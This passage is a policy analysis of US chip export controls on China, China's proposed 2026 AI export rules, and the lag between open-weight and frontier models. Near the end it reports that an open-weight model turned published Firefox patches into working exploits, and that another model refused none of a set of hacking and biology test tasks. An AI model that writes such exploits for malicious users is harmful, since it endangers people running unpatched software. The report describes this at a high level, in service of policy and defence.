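Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed. After three years of tightening, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. In their view, the controls may have caused this, because they forced Chinese companies to find cheaper methods and build a self-sufficient industry, and the companies then gave their models away.

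The gap has narrowed on some measures, but this is weak evidence that the controls had no effect, since it might have narrowed faster without them. The claim that the controls sped up Chinese work is plausible for chips, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, and those purchases pay for better Huawei chips. The claim is less convincing for models. American developers also have strong reasons to cut the cost of training, and a more efficient method produces a better model if the developer has more chips. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200 after Washington had allowed some exports, to push demand towards Chinese chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Beijing might therefore have promoted Chinese chips to some extent even without the controls, though earlier restrictions may have made it keener to do so.

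Supporters of controls usually point to chips instead of models. Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Feith expects this gap to matter more over time because larger models and more experiments need more computing power. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that the closed developers' lead had not grown despite their advantage in computing power.

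The two camps mostly describe different things, and both can be right. There is strong evidence that China has far less computing power, and the controls very probably contributed to this shortage. But the evidence that the shortage has held back the best Chinese models by more than a few months is weak.

A middle position fits these facts best. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls may buy time, especially those on chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer decide which country leads in AI. American Action Forum reaches a similar view, partly because Western technology controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's development but did not stop it from obtaining the technology. Neither estimates how long the delay would be for AI.

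A chip shortage could also limit the use of Chinese models more than their quality, because serving customers takes computing power every day, while training happens once. A company that cannot serve many customers itself has an added reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. If chip controls encourage open releases, they delay dangerous abilities slightly but make those abilities harder to control when they arrive. This is conjecture, and companies also publish weights to win users and attract engineers.

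### Controls on open-weight models at their source

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A government has more influence before publication, over the chips used to train the model, access to stronger models that a developer might copy, and the decision to publish.

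On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls may give China power over publication. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order in June, by contrast, treated use over the internet as an export.

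The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect models such as Kimi K3. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

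The exemption makes sense, because officials cannot use a licence to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The effect on safety depends on how they handle new releases. A licence that required a test for dangerous abilities would work like a domestic safety rule and protect people in every country. If officials used the licence mainly to keep valuable technology from rivals, it might still delay some dangerous releases by accident.

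### What the delay was worth

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It saw an unusually large jump in abilities in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would match these models in October or November, but UK AISI warns that earlier lags do not predict how soon that will happen.

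Some defenders used the time, including Mozilla, which fixed the 271 Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. But they could do this only because Anthropic had given selected partners early access. Chip controls may have lengthened the period before attackers had an equivalent model, but nobody has measured by how much.

Defenders can waste such time because developers of open-source software often publish a repair in their code before users receive it as an update. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the same browser, Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker does not need a model that can find new flaws, because the repair reveals where the flaw is. Sending out updates faster would reduce this danger whichever country the model came from.

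Slowing Chinese developers can also achieve only so much, because American companies publish weights too. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Amazon itself relied on Chinese work, the public would still have had Ergo if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing. On this measure, chip controls on China could then have lengthened the general lag by at most about 12 more weeks. Export controls on chips do not restrict Amazon's training in the United States, so any further delay would have to come from a domestic rule on publishing weights.

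Domestic rules could address several parts of the same risk by requiring tests before American companies publish weights, and stronger protection of closed models against theft and copying. Governments can also help organisations repair their systems. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies issued a warning that urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

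Neither American domestic rules nor chip controls can make a Chinese developer add safeguards before it publishes a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. A delay of a few months would have made people wait longer to download the model without changing how it responded.

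Moonshot took a more direct approach with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This domestic control, chosen by a developer in China, could protect Americans as much as Chinese users. Its value depends on how easily someone can restore the ability with further training, which outsiders can test now that they can download the model.
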